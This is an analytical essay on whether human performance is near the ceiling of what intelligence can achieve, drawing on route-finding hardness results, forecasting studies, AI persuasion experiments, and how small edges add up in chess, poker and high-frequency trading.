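If the distances can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a route within a fixed percentage of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose a map shows 20 towns and some roads between them, and we want to know whether a round trip can visit every town once using only those roads. This question is NP-hard in general. Give each existing road a length of 1 and each missing road a length of a million. If such a trip exists, the best route has length 20, and otherwise every route is longer than a million. A fast method that always came within 1,000 times the best length would answer the question,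 because it would return a route no longer than 20,000 exactly when the trip exists.

If someone adds a large enough constant to every entry in a table, going direct is never longer than going via a third place, so Christofides's guarantee applies. Every route gets longer by the same amount, so the best route stays the same. Whether anyone can guarantee a small percentage above the optimum therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on the decision. The constant doesn't change the differential ratio, and Amano and Makino's method gets at least three-quarters of the way from the worst route to the best on any table.

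Other problems also have proven limits. Suppose an organiser wants to divide people into four teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on different teams. Assigning people at random separates three-quarters of the rival pairs on average. Nagda and colleagues proved that guaranteeing more than 98.7 per cent of the maximum is NP-hard.

These limits apply to the worst cases, so they don't show that people's gaps are large in practice. They also apply to a superintelligence, which could not give such guarantees quickly either unless P = NP. But they show that the psychologists tested people on one of the easiest versions of the problem. A paint factory that orders its jobs to minimise cleaning between colours also has a travelling salesman problem, but its cleaning times need not behave like distances on a map. A 5 per cent gap on a screen of dots is therefore weak evidence about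 how well the factory's planner does.

### Tasks without partial credit

For some tasks, an answer that is 99 per cent right is still a failure. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each with three parts, at least one of which must be true. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. If each variable is set by a coin toss, a condition whose parts involve different variables fails with probability 1/8, because all three parts must be false. Coin tossing therefore satisfies 7/8 of such conditions on average.

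With 1,000 conditions, setting the variables by coin flip satisfies about 875. If all 1,000 can be satisfied together, a person who satisfies 990 is 1 per cent below the optimum and has not solved the problem. The person may not even be close to a solution, because changing a variable to fix one condition can break others, and every full solution may differ from the current answer in many variables.

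Proofs are similar, and so are designs that must meet every requirement. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, nearly all of it was sound, but one step failed, and he and Richard Taylor needed about a year to get around it. The unfinished work was still valuable because most of it survived, but it didn't yet prove the theorem, and nobody could have told from the share of correct steps how long the repair would take.

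In tasks like these, a small improvement on each part can greatly improve the whole. If an argument has 100 steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument is right 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is right 90 per cent of the time.

Even the route experiments look different when scored this way. On the harder problems that Yi and colleagues analysed, students came close to the shortest route on average but almost never found it, while a solver finds it every time. The success rate still can't exceed 100%, but people are far below that.

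### When the percentage is the right measure

A defender of the ceiling argument can reply that nobody chose kilometres to make people look good, and that distance has a natural zero. A van that drives 5 per cent further burns roughly 5 per cent more fuel, and its owner pays for all the fuel, including the part that no planner could avoid. The 5 per cent is therefore a fair measure of the owner's extra fuel cost, and the 41 per cent would be misleading. Adding the driver's time is also reasonable if the owner wants to know how much of the whole delivery bill better planning could save. In the ten-stop example, it could save 1 per cent.

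This is a good reply for routes, and for any task where people care about the total. It works less well when different people care about different totals. Gwern notes that shipping is a major cost for logistics companies and that their profits are only a few per cent of revenue, so removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency from their planning would be a major advantage. Suppose a firm takes in £1,000 and spends £970, including £500 on driving. Cutting the cost of driving by 2 per cent saves £10, which is only about 1 per cent of the firm's costs but raises its profit by a third, from £30 to £40.

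The £10 is the same on either scale, so the ceiling argument is stronger when stated as an amount. However intelligent a route planner is, it can save this firm at most a certain number of pounds on its present deliveries. Whether that amount is small depends on the firm's margins and its rivals, which the optimality gap doesn't measure. Forecasting has no common unit like the pound, so the choice of scoring rule can make the same advantage look small or large.

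## How much forecasting and persuasion can still improve

A computer program can find the shortest route, so psychologists can measure how much longer people's routes are. Nobody can measure how far election forecasts fall short of the best possible forecast, because chance decides an unknown part of the result. Applying the ceiling argument to forecasting therefore requires claiming that people are close to an unknown limit.

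### A limit set by chance

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, counting each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, a 30 per cent chance of a rail strike and a 60 per cent chance that a bill will pass. It rains, there is no strike and the bill fails. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the score is their mean, about 0.16. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

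Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always forecasts a 70 per cent chance of heads will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and someone who always forecasts 60 per cent will average 0.22. A better forecaster could remove only the extra 0.01, which is the square of the second person's mistake, 0.7 − 0.6. The other 0.21 is irreducible.

It is irreducible only for people who know nothing about the individual toss. Suppose someone could use footage of the coin leaving the hand to sort the tosses into two equal groups, one with a 90 per cent chance of heads and the other with a 50 per cent chance. That person could score 0.17. The score of the person who always says 60 per cent is about 5 per cent worse than the best possible without the footage, and 29 per cent worse than the best possible with it.

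Nobody can calculate the optimality gap for election forecasts, because that would require knowing both the true chances and what information a better forecaster could find. A particular election happens only once, so we can't estimate its chances by repeating it, as we could by tossing a biased coin a thousand times. The only certain limit is that a forecaster can't improve a Brier score by more than its current value, since a perfect score is zero.

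### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, applied the idea of irreducible error to superintelligence in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They attribute machines' large advantage over people at chess to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most real work. They predict that AI will "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think many of the others have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it.

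"AI as Normal Technology" names forecasting and persuasion as two areas where human performance is already near the limit. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams or use simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuasion, but only for the task of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

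Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest. In an earlier evaluation of AI models, some of the persuasion tests required people to give up nothing, and others required them to give up little, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

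Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their predictions are imprecise, because they are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading or poor calibration when forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. If an AI beat a team of experts only because it was better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor might reasonably say that they had this kind of small advantage in mind.

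The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the limit is at the human level. It also argues that there is no single human level, because exceptional people greatly exceed the average and others later overtake them.

Superforecasters are people who consistently do best in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead.

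The AI Futures Project suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the limit at professional pundits if they had been writing in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without tools in 2020. It adds that evolution had no particular reason to give people the best possible Brier scores.

People keep breaking records, which is a good reason not to assume that the current record is the limit. But they also break records as they get close to a limit, by smaller and smaller amounts, so we need to know how big the improvements are. The AI Futures Project concedes that the room left in forecasting "may not be very much" and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

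### Prediction markets and simple models

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence on the size of the improvements. It compares simple statistical models with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. The comparison covers more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

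The crudest football model gave the home team a 58 per cent chance of winning every game. A slightly better one added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team had won 75 per cent of its last 16 games and the visitors 50 per cent, this model gave the home team a 70.5 per cent chance. The crudest film model predicted that every film would take the average, $8.1 million, in its opening weekend. The better one used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film.

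The table shows the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For probabilities, this is the square root of the Brier score. The film figures use the natural logarithm of revenue because some films earn hundreds of times more than others.

| What they predicted | Crudest model | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
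| Football, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets beat the simple models by only about 3 per cent on football points and 6 per cent on films. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings sharply diminishing returns and that prediction may have severe limits. They doubted that differences of a few per cent would matter much in politics or business, where the events are infrequent and a forecast is only one part of a decision.

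Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, has since used the result to argue that AI forecasters may level off near the best humans. The blogger Scott Alexander describes Reeves's argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Reeves reasons that if markets full of motivated people barely beat a three-parameter formula, the formula may already be near the best possible, and most of the remaining error may be chance.

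The study fits that explanation but can't establish it. Two forecasters without the camera will get similar scores on the bent coin, however much the camera would help. The film market's error of 0.65 means its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of nearly two. Some of that error is surely due to luck, but a better judge of films might have avoided some of the rest, and comparing the market with a formula can't show how much.

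### Alexander's reply

Alexander puts the chance that AIs will far surpass top humans at about 70 per cent. He points out that the simple football model beat the crudest one by 0.8 points, and the market beat the simple model by another 0.4. The market's gain was therefore half as large as the gain from accounting for which teams were playing and how good they were. As with routes, the same improvement can look large or small depending on the comparison.

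This works less well for films. The simple film model reduced the error by 1.21, and the market reduced it by only another 0.04, about a thirtieth as much. Alexander answers that the simple model already had very good information, because it used the number of screens, which separates a film showing on three screens from one showing on ten thousand. That is fair, and the number of screens is itself partly a forecast, since cinemas give more screens to films they expect to do well.

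Alexander also argues that sport is a bad guide because people design it to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, since few people would watch a contest whose winner was obvious. Nobody evens out the two sides in geopolitics, so some questions are very easy. He suggests that even the most one-sided game in a league might be a 90–10 bet, while the chance that the United States will bomb Canada in the next month is below 1 per cent.

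Goel and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, which made up 37 per cent of their data. The crudest model did worse on these games, with an error of 15.1 points, but the simple model's error was 13.5 and the two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2. The markets' advantage over the simple model stayed small even when the teams were unequal.

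Alexander is not convinced, because of figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical. Its professional forecasters have a Brier score 0.13 better than someone who always says 50 per cent, while the markets in the sports data were only 0.04 better. He concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures suggest is possible.

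This shows that we can't apply the sports limit directly to politics, but not that professionals have more room to improve. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so the professionals' score is about 0.12, compared with about 0.21 for the football markets. A perfect score is 0, so a better forecaster could improve on the professionals by at most 0.12 on the Metaculus questions, and perhaps by much less. The professionals' large lead over someone who always says 50 per cent may come mostly from easy questions, on which any sensible person would also have a large lead.

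Alexander suggests that questions differ in how much chance they involve. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a sufficiently clever person could work out now. If so, the irreducible error on that question is very small, and people disagree widely about it because of ignorance. But nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, so it would be hard to show that a superintelligence had done better on the kind of question where it might gain most.

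### How good the best possible forecaster might be

Alexander tries to estimate the limit with three "anchors". For each one, he takes a past improvement and estimates how the best AI would score if it beat the best humans by the same amount. His scale is based on Metaculus scores. An average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, a leading team called Samotsvety between 40 and 50, and a perfect forecaster 100.

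The first anchor is the improvement from a simple model to a prediction market in the 2010 study, which gives a best possible score of 56. The second is Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals, which gives 65. The third comes from chess, where the best programs can give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this to three pawns, which he says is three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He assumes the best AI's lead over Samotsvety would likewise be three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals, and gets 85.

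He illustrates the scores with a hypothetical event that a prediction market puts at 50 per cent and that then happens. On average, the three AIs would have put it at 54, 56 and 62 per cent.

Those figures sound tiny, partly because they are averages that include cases where the AI moved the wrong way. Suppose a calibrated AI splits the market's 50 per cent questions into two equal groups, putting one at 64 per cent and the other at 36 per cent. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent come from the first group and 36 per cent from the second, so the average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36, or about 54 per cent. An AI that matched the lowest anchor could therefore turn coin-flip questions into odds of nearly two to one. The table does the same for the other anchors, and its last two columns are calculated from Alexander's percentages under the same assumptions.

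| Anchor | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | How it could split 50 per cent questions | Brier score on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market over simple model | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess programs over champions | 85 | 62% | 75% and 25% | 0.19 |

The market itself would score 0.25 on these questions. The lowest anchor therefore cuts the error by 8 per cent and the highest by about a quarter. Alexander says even four percentage points would excite him, because he usually already has a rough idea of an event's chances and checks a market to see whether they are closer to 55 or 75 per cent.

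He admits that all of this is very rough. He guessed some of the reference scores with "napkin math" that relied partly on AI. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own record page, which he calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. If 40 is right, Samotsvety's lead over the professionals falls from 15 points to 5, and the second and third anchors drop a long way. The third is imprecise even on his own figures, since adding three 15-point leads to Samotsvety's 50 gives 95, not 85.

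The bigger weakness is that none of the anchors measures how predictable the world is. They record how much past improvements achieved, and the next one could be much larger or smaller. A chess program's lead over the world champion is particularly weak evidence, because chess involves no chance and both players see the whole board. The anchors do show that an AI could be close to people in percentage terms and still forecast noticeably better.

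### AI forecasters against professionals

When Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark in February 2026, it reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. It projected that the models would pass its community of users by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. The projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt. Specialised systems do better because they guide a model through long research before it gives a probability.

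Alexander tried to account for this in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus had estimated that specialised systems were worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. He added that to the trend, which put the best AIs at about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals. At about 0.9 points a month, AIs would catch up in about six months.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), this meant that the two were statistically indistinguishable. Harford, in the Arabic newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for the general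 public, where higher is better.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AIs forecast the same fifty or so questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI came third. On 5 September, an AI won for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours by his own estimate, using a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing power.

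With so few questions, luck matters a lot. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in it again partway through the summer. The entrants are not necessarily the best human forecasters, as Hindustan Times notes, and the questions look only about four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

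*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AIs as now matching or beating top human forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander is more doubtful about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts he spoke to thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters.

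These results, so far a draw, fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, calls their claim a great test case. If AIs level off at about the standard of the best humans, he thinks there may be something special about that standard. At the present rate of improvement, we should know within a year or two whether they do.

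The test may be less clear than that, because people already use AI for much of their research. The human standard is rising too, so a continuing draw might only show that people with AI can keep up with AI. AIs may also do well by using evidence that people leave out. For one Metaculus question, an AI read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. A person could have found and translated them, but most forecasters would not have spent the time. The extra evidence is a bit like the camera in the coin example. It may let an AI get below what looked like the irreducible error, even if the AI is no better at judging evidence.

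Nobody knows where forecasters will stop improving. Weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead because of chaos in the atmosphere, but no one has found a similar limit for political forecasts.

### Persuasion

There is no best possible persuader to compare people with, so researchers can only test people against machines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, which consisted of four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

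In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured persuasion by how much further the participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

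The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

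| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Extra effect of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. The AI was more persuasive than every group, and its average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any individual persuader in the first two experiments. The best of them, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

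People fell well short of what was possible in these conversations, apparently because they wrote less and more slowly than the AI. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

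This result gives the ceiling argument some support, because the best people did as well as the AI at equal speed and length. But it doesn't show that either was near a limit, since the researchers had prompted the AI to persuade by supplying a lot of information, and short messages leave little room for that. The result also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They said that speed was irrelevant in most areas and gave persuasion as an example of a task where people were near the limit, but here speed probably accounted for much of the AI's lead.

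In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much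 they gave.

None of the four experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. Changing your mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against your own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a £20 donation as a test, so a donation from a £1 bonus can't count either. They also had teams with simple tools in mind, whereas the persuaders in these experiments worked alone and could not paste in prepared text.

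The experiments do weaken the reason for the prediction, that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. To defend it, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to argue that persuasion works differently when self-interest is at stake, perhaps because people check claims more carefully when they have something to lose. That is plausible, and the experiments can't rule it out. But participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

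A direct test would have to persuade people to do things that harm them, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow, so better evidence may have to come from records of fraud. Persuasive effects fade, but this is less reassuring for fraud than for politics, because a fraudster only needs the victim to stay persuaded until the money is gone.

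## How a small advantage per decision decides a contest

Another reply to the ceiling argument accepts that people are close to the best possible performance but says the remaining gap still matters. In a contest, whoever does better wins, even if the difference is tiny. Gwern gives the example of a horse or an athlete who wins a race by a fraction of a second. He also claims that choosing each move slightly better in a chess game leads to almost certain victory.

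Whether a slight advantage is enough depends on how many decisions the contest involves, how much luck there is, and how sharply the prize depends on performance.

### Adding up small edges

Suppose two rivals make a long series of decisions, and the better one gains an average lead of 0.02 per decision. Luck also moves the lead up or down after each decision, with a standard deviation of 1, so the average gain is one-fiftieth of the usual effect of luck. After n decisions, the average lead is 0.02n. If the luck in each decision is independent, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the lead is only √n. The chance that the better rival is ahead is therefore Φ(0.02√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

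| Edge per decision | Chance of being ahead after 100 decisions | After 10,000 decisions | Decisions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | Over 99.9% | About 270 |
| 0.02 | 58% | 98% | About 6,800 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 69% | About 108,000 |

If the edge is half as large, the better rival needs four times as many decisions to be equally sure of being ahead.

The model depends heavily on the luck in each decision being independent. If the same luck affects many decisions, as when all of a general's plans rely on one weather forecast, the shared part doesn't cancel out. With a correlation of just 0.01 between the luck in any two decisions, an edge of 0.02 gives at most about a 58 per cent chance of being ahead, however many decisions there are.

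The model also gives only the chance of being ahead. A small advantage is decisive only if whoever is ahead takes most of the prize. If the prize is shared in proportion to results, being slightly ahead earns only slightly more, as the ceiling argument implies.

### How sharply the prize depends on performance

Economists often describe this with a contest function that Gordon Tullock made popular. If two rivals have strengths x and y, the first wins with probability x^r / (x^r + y^r), where r measures how decisive the contest is. A raffle has r = 1, so someone who holds 103 tickets against a rival's 100 wins 51 per cent of the time. With the same 3 per cent advantage, the stronger side wins 57 per cent of the time at r = 10, 71 per cent at r = 30 and 95 per cent at r = 100.

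Chess ratings use the same function in another form. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) gives the Elo formula for a player's expected score as 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A 3 per cent advantage is equivalent to a lead of 5 rating points at r = 1 and 513 points at r = 100, the latter being about the difference between a world-class player and a master.

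Nobody can determine r for a task in advance, though, and its value depends on how we measure strength. Chess has enough data to estimate r.

### What an extra error costs in chess

Chess programs, or engines, evaluate positions in pawns, so they can estimate how much worse a move was than the best one available. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to do this for thousands of moves by players of similar ratings. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. They also gave errors less weight when one side already had an advantage, because players in lopsided positions seem to care less about small differences.

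The table gives their results for games from 2006 to 2009. The average game lasts 40 moves a side, according to *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016), which covered 4.78 million games. The fourth column is therefore the average error multiplied by the 32 moves that remain after the first eight. The last column comes from the Elo formula.

| Rating | Average error per move (pawns) | How often the player chose the engine's first choice | Error over 32 moves (pawns) | Expected score against a 2700 player |
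|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.056 | 56.3% | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2400 | 0.074 | 51.8% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 2200 | 0.092 | 48.3% | 2.9 | 5% |
| 1900 | 0.125 | 45.0% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 1600 | 0.137 | 42.9% | 4.4 | 0.2% |

A master rated 2200 loses less than a tenth of a pawn per move. That is 0.036 pawns a move more than a 2700 player loses, or a little over one pawn in a whole game, and the master can expect to score only 5 per cent against that player. A 1600 player loses about a seventh of a pawn per move. All three look close to the best possible play on this scale, yet the 1600 player has almost no chance against the 2700 player.

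These figures give two estimates of r. If strength means how often a player finds the engine's first choice, the 2700 player is 17 per cent stronger than the 2200 player, and r must be about 19 to produce the expected score. If strength means one divided by the average error, the 2700 player is 64 per cent stronger and r is about 6. Using the first measure, a 3 per cent advantage would give an expected score of about 64 per cent in a single game. A small advantage therefore matters much more in chess than in a raffle, but much less than in a contest with r = 100.

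Regan and Haworth evaluated moves with Rybka 3, which they rated at about 2650 to 2700 at this setting, so it was not much stronger than the best players in the study. Some of the moves it counted as a 2700 player's errors may have been good, and it must have missed some real errors too. The comparison between ratings is therefore more reliable than the estimate of any player's distance from perfect play.

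Average error also leaves out when the errors happen. *Game Intelligence* (2023) calls this the main weakness of such measures, because an error of a given size matters far more in a level position than in a winning one. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) uses a formula that turns an engine's evaluation into a percentage chance of winning. By that formula, losing a pawn lowers a player's chance from 50 to 41 per cent in a level position, but only from 97.5 to 96.5 per cent when the player is ten pawns ahead.

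*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) describes an experiment in which an engine played itself at a strength of 1500, roughly that of a player past the beginner stage, while a much stronger version chose one or two of White's moves. A program used a strong move only when it estimated that the move would improve the final result more now than at the best later opportunity it expected. White averaged 0.515 without help, 0.705 with one well-timed move and 0.822 with two. When the strong moves came at random points, one made no difference and even five raised the score only to 0.585.

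Two moves are about 5 per cent of a player's moves in an average game, so someone comparing the two sides move by move would find them equally good on about 95 per cent of moves, even though one side was scoring 82 per cent. Engines that play badly on purpose make different mistakes from people, so the exact figures may not carry over to human games, which Keren has not yet tested. If results in other contests also depend on a few critical decisions, the average gap between two competitors' decisions can greatly understate the advantage of the one who gets those few right.

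### Repeated games and draws

Playing more games also helps the stronger side. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, probably the top-rated chess engine in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. Gwern treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

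That isn't quite right, because an expected score counts a draw as half a win. A score of 0.94 could come from 94 per cent wins and 6 per cent losses, or from 88 per cent wins, 12 per cent draws and no losses. In the second case, Carlsen would be twice as likely to avoid losing a single game, but he could never win a match. He could only tie one by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Correcting the mistake strengthens Gwern's conclusion in this example.

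Real results fall between these extremes. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, scored 4 points out of 44 against the engine, with one win and six draws. The engine scored 91 per cent of the points but won only 84 per cent of the games.

Engines have also improved since Gwern's example. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) puts the engine Stockfish at about 3600, which would give it an expected score of 0.98 against Carlsen at his peak. That score is only a rough guide, because engines get their ratings mainly from playing other engines and people get theirs from playing people.

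Draws support the ceiling argument when both players are nearly perfect. Suppose an optimal player beats a very good one in 2 per cent of games and draws the rest. The expected score is 0.51, equivalent to a lead of only 7 rating points. In a 14-game match, the length of the 2026 world championship, the optimal player would win 25 per cent of the time and tie otherwise. More intelligence could not improve on that, because the other player makes too few mistakes to exploit.

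Draws are already common among the best human chess players. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reports that the challenger led by two wins to none at the halfway point of the 2026 championship, with the other five games drawn. But the draws show only that the two players were close in strength. Both could still be far from perfect, and the results of people against engines suggest that they are.

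Repetition eventually favours an optimal player who never loses. If that player wins 2 per cent of games, they have an 87 per cent chance of at least one win in 100 games, and one win is enough to win the match.

### Poker, where the optimum is nearly known

Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, but researchers have come very close to perfect play in one form of poker. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a game for two players in which the size of each bet is fixed. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe a program called Cepheus, which played against itself for 68.5 days on 200 computers and kept shifting towards choices that would have done better. Even an opponent who knew its strategy and had the perfect reply to it would win less than one-thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that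 players must make before seeing their cards.)

That advantage is too small to notice in a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who plays the perfect reply for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years. Even then, the opponent would have about a one in 20 chance of ending up behind.

After the program's first publication in 2015, visitors to a website could play against it. Bowling and colleagues analyzed the 821 usernames that had played at least 500 hands. The players with the best results were probably lucky as well as skilled, so the researchers sorted the players into five groups using half of each player's hands, then used the other half to measure each group's losses. The weakest group lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the strongest lost 87. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker opponent.

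A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, which is the average compulsory bet. The strongest group lost 0.087 big blinds per hand to Cepheus, so it had closed 88 per cent of the gap between folding every hand and nearly perfect play. Luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so Cepheus's edge was 0.087 / 5, or about 0.017 standard deviations per hand. This is close to the edge of 0.02 in the first model.

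The table applies that model to the poker results. Polaris, an earlier program, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. It is the best available stand-in for professional players, though a program and a person of equal strength might not lose to Cepheus at the same rate.

| Opponent of Cepheus | Loss per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Chance that Cepheus is ahead after 100 hands | After 10,000 hands |
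|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth of visitors | 225 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Strongest fifth of visitors | 87 | 57% | 96% |
| Polaris, 2008 version | 22 | 52% | 67% |

In a short match, luck matters far more than skill. Cepheus would need to play Polaris for about 137,000 hands to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, which would take nearly two months at 12 hours a day. If the best professionals are as good as Polaris, the ceiling argument roughly holds for an evening of poker against them but not for a career, over which Cepheus's small advantage per hand would add up.

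The visitors played without stakes, and some were probably careless, so 87 may be higher than those players would lose in a serious game. But losses to Cepheus may also understate how much players could lose to a better opponent. Cepheus plays so that nobody can beat it, and it doesn't look for its opponent's weaknesses. A strategy designed to exploit them could win much more. Against Polaris, Cepheus won 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the best possible strategy against Polaris would have won 235. A person's losses to a nearly optimal player are therefore a poor guide to how much they could lose to someone who studies their habits.

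### Races with one winner

On a stock exchange, a tiny advantage in speed can be worth almost as much to a trader as a large one. When the price of a share changes, offers at the old price remain for a moment. Some firms rush to accept them, and the firms that made them rush to cancel. The firm whose message arrives first gets what it wanted and the others get nothing, so r is almost infinite in this contest.

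Trade records do not show the traders who lost a race, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages, which include failed attempts. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But races made up about 20 per cent of trading volume, and they estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

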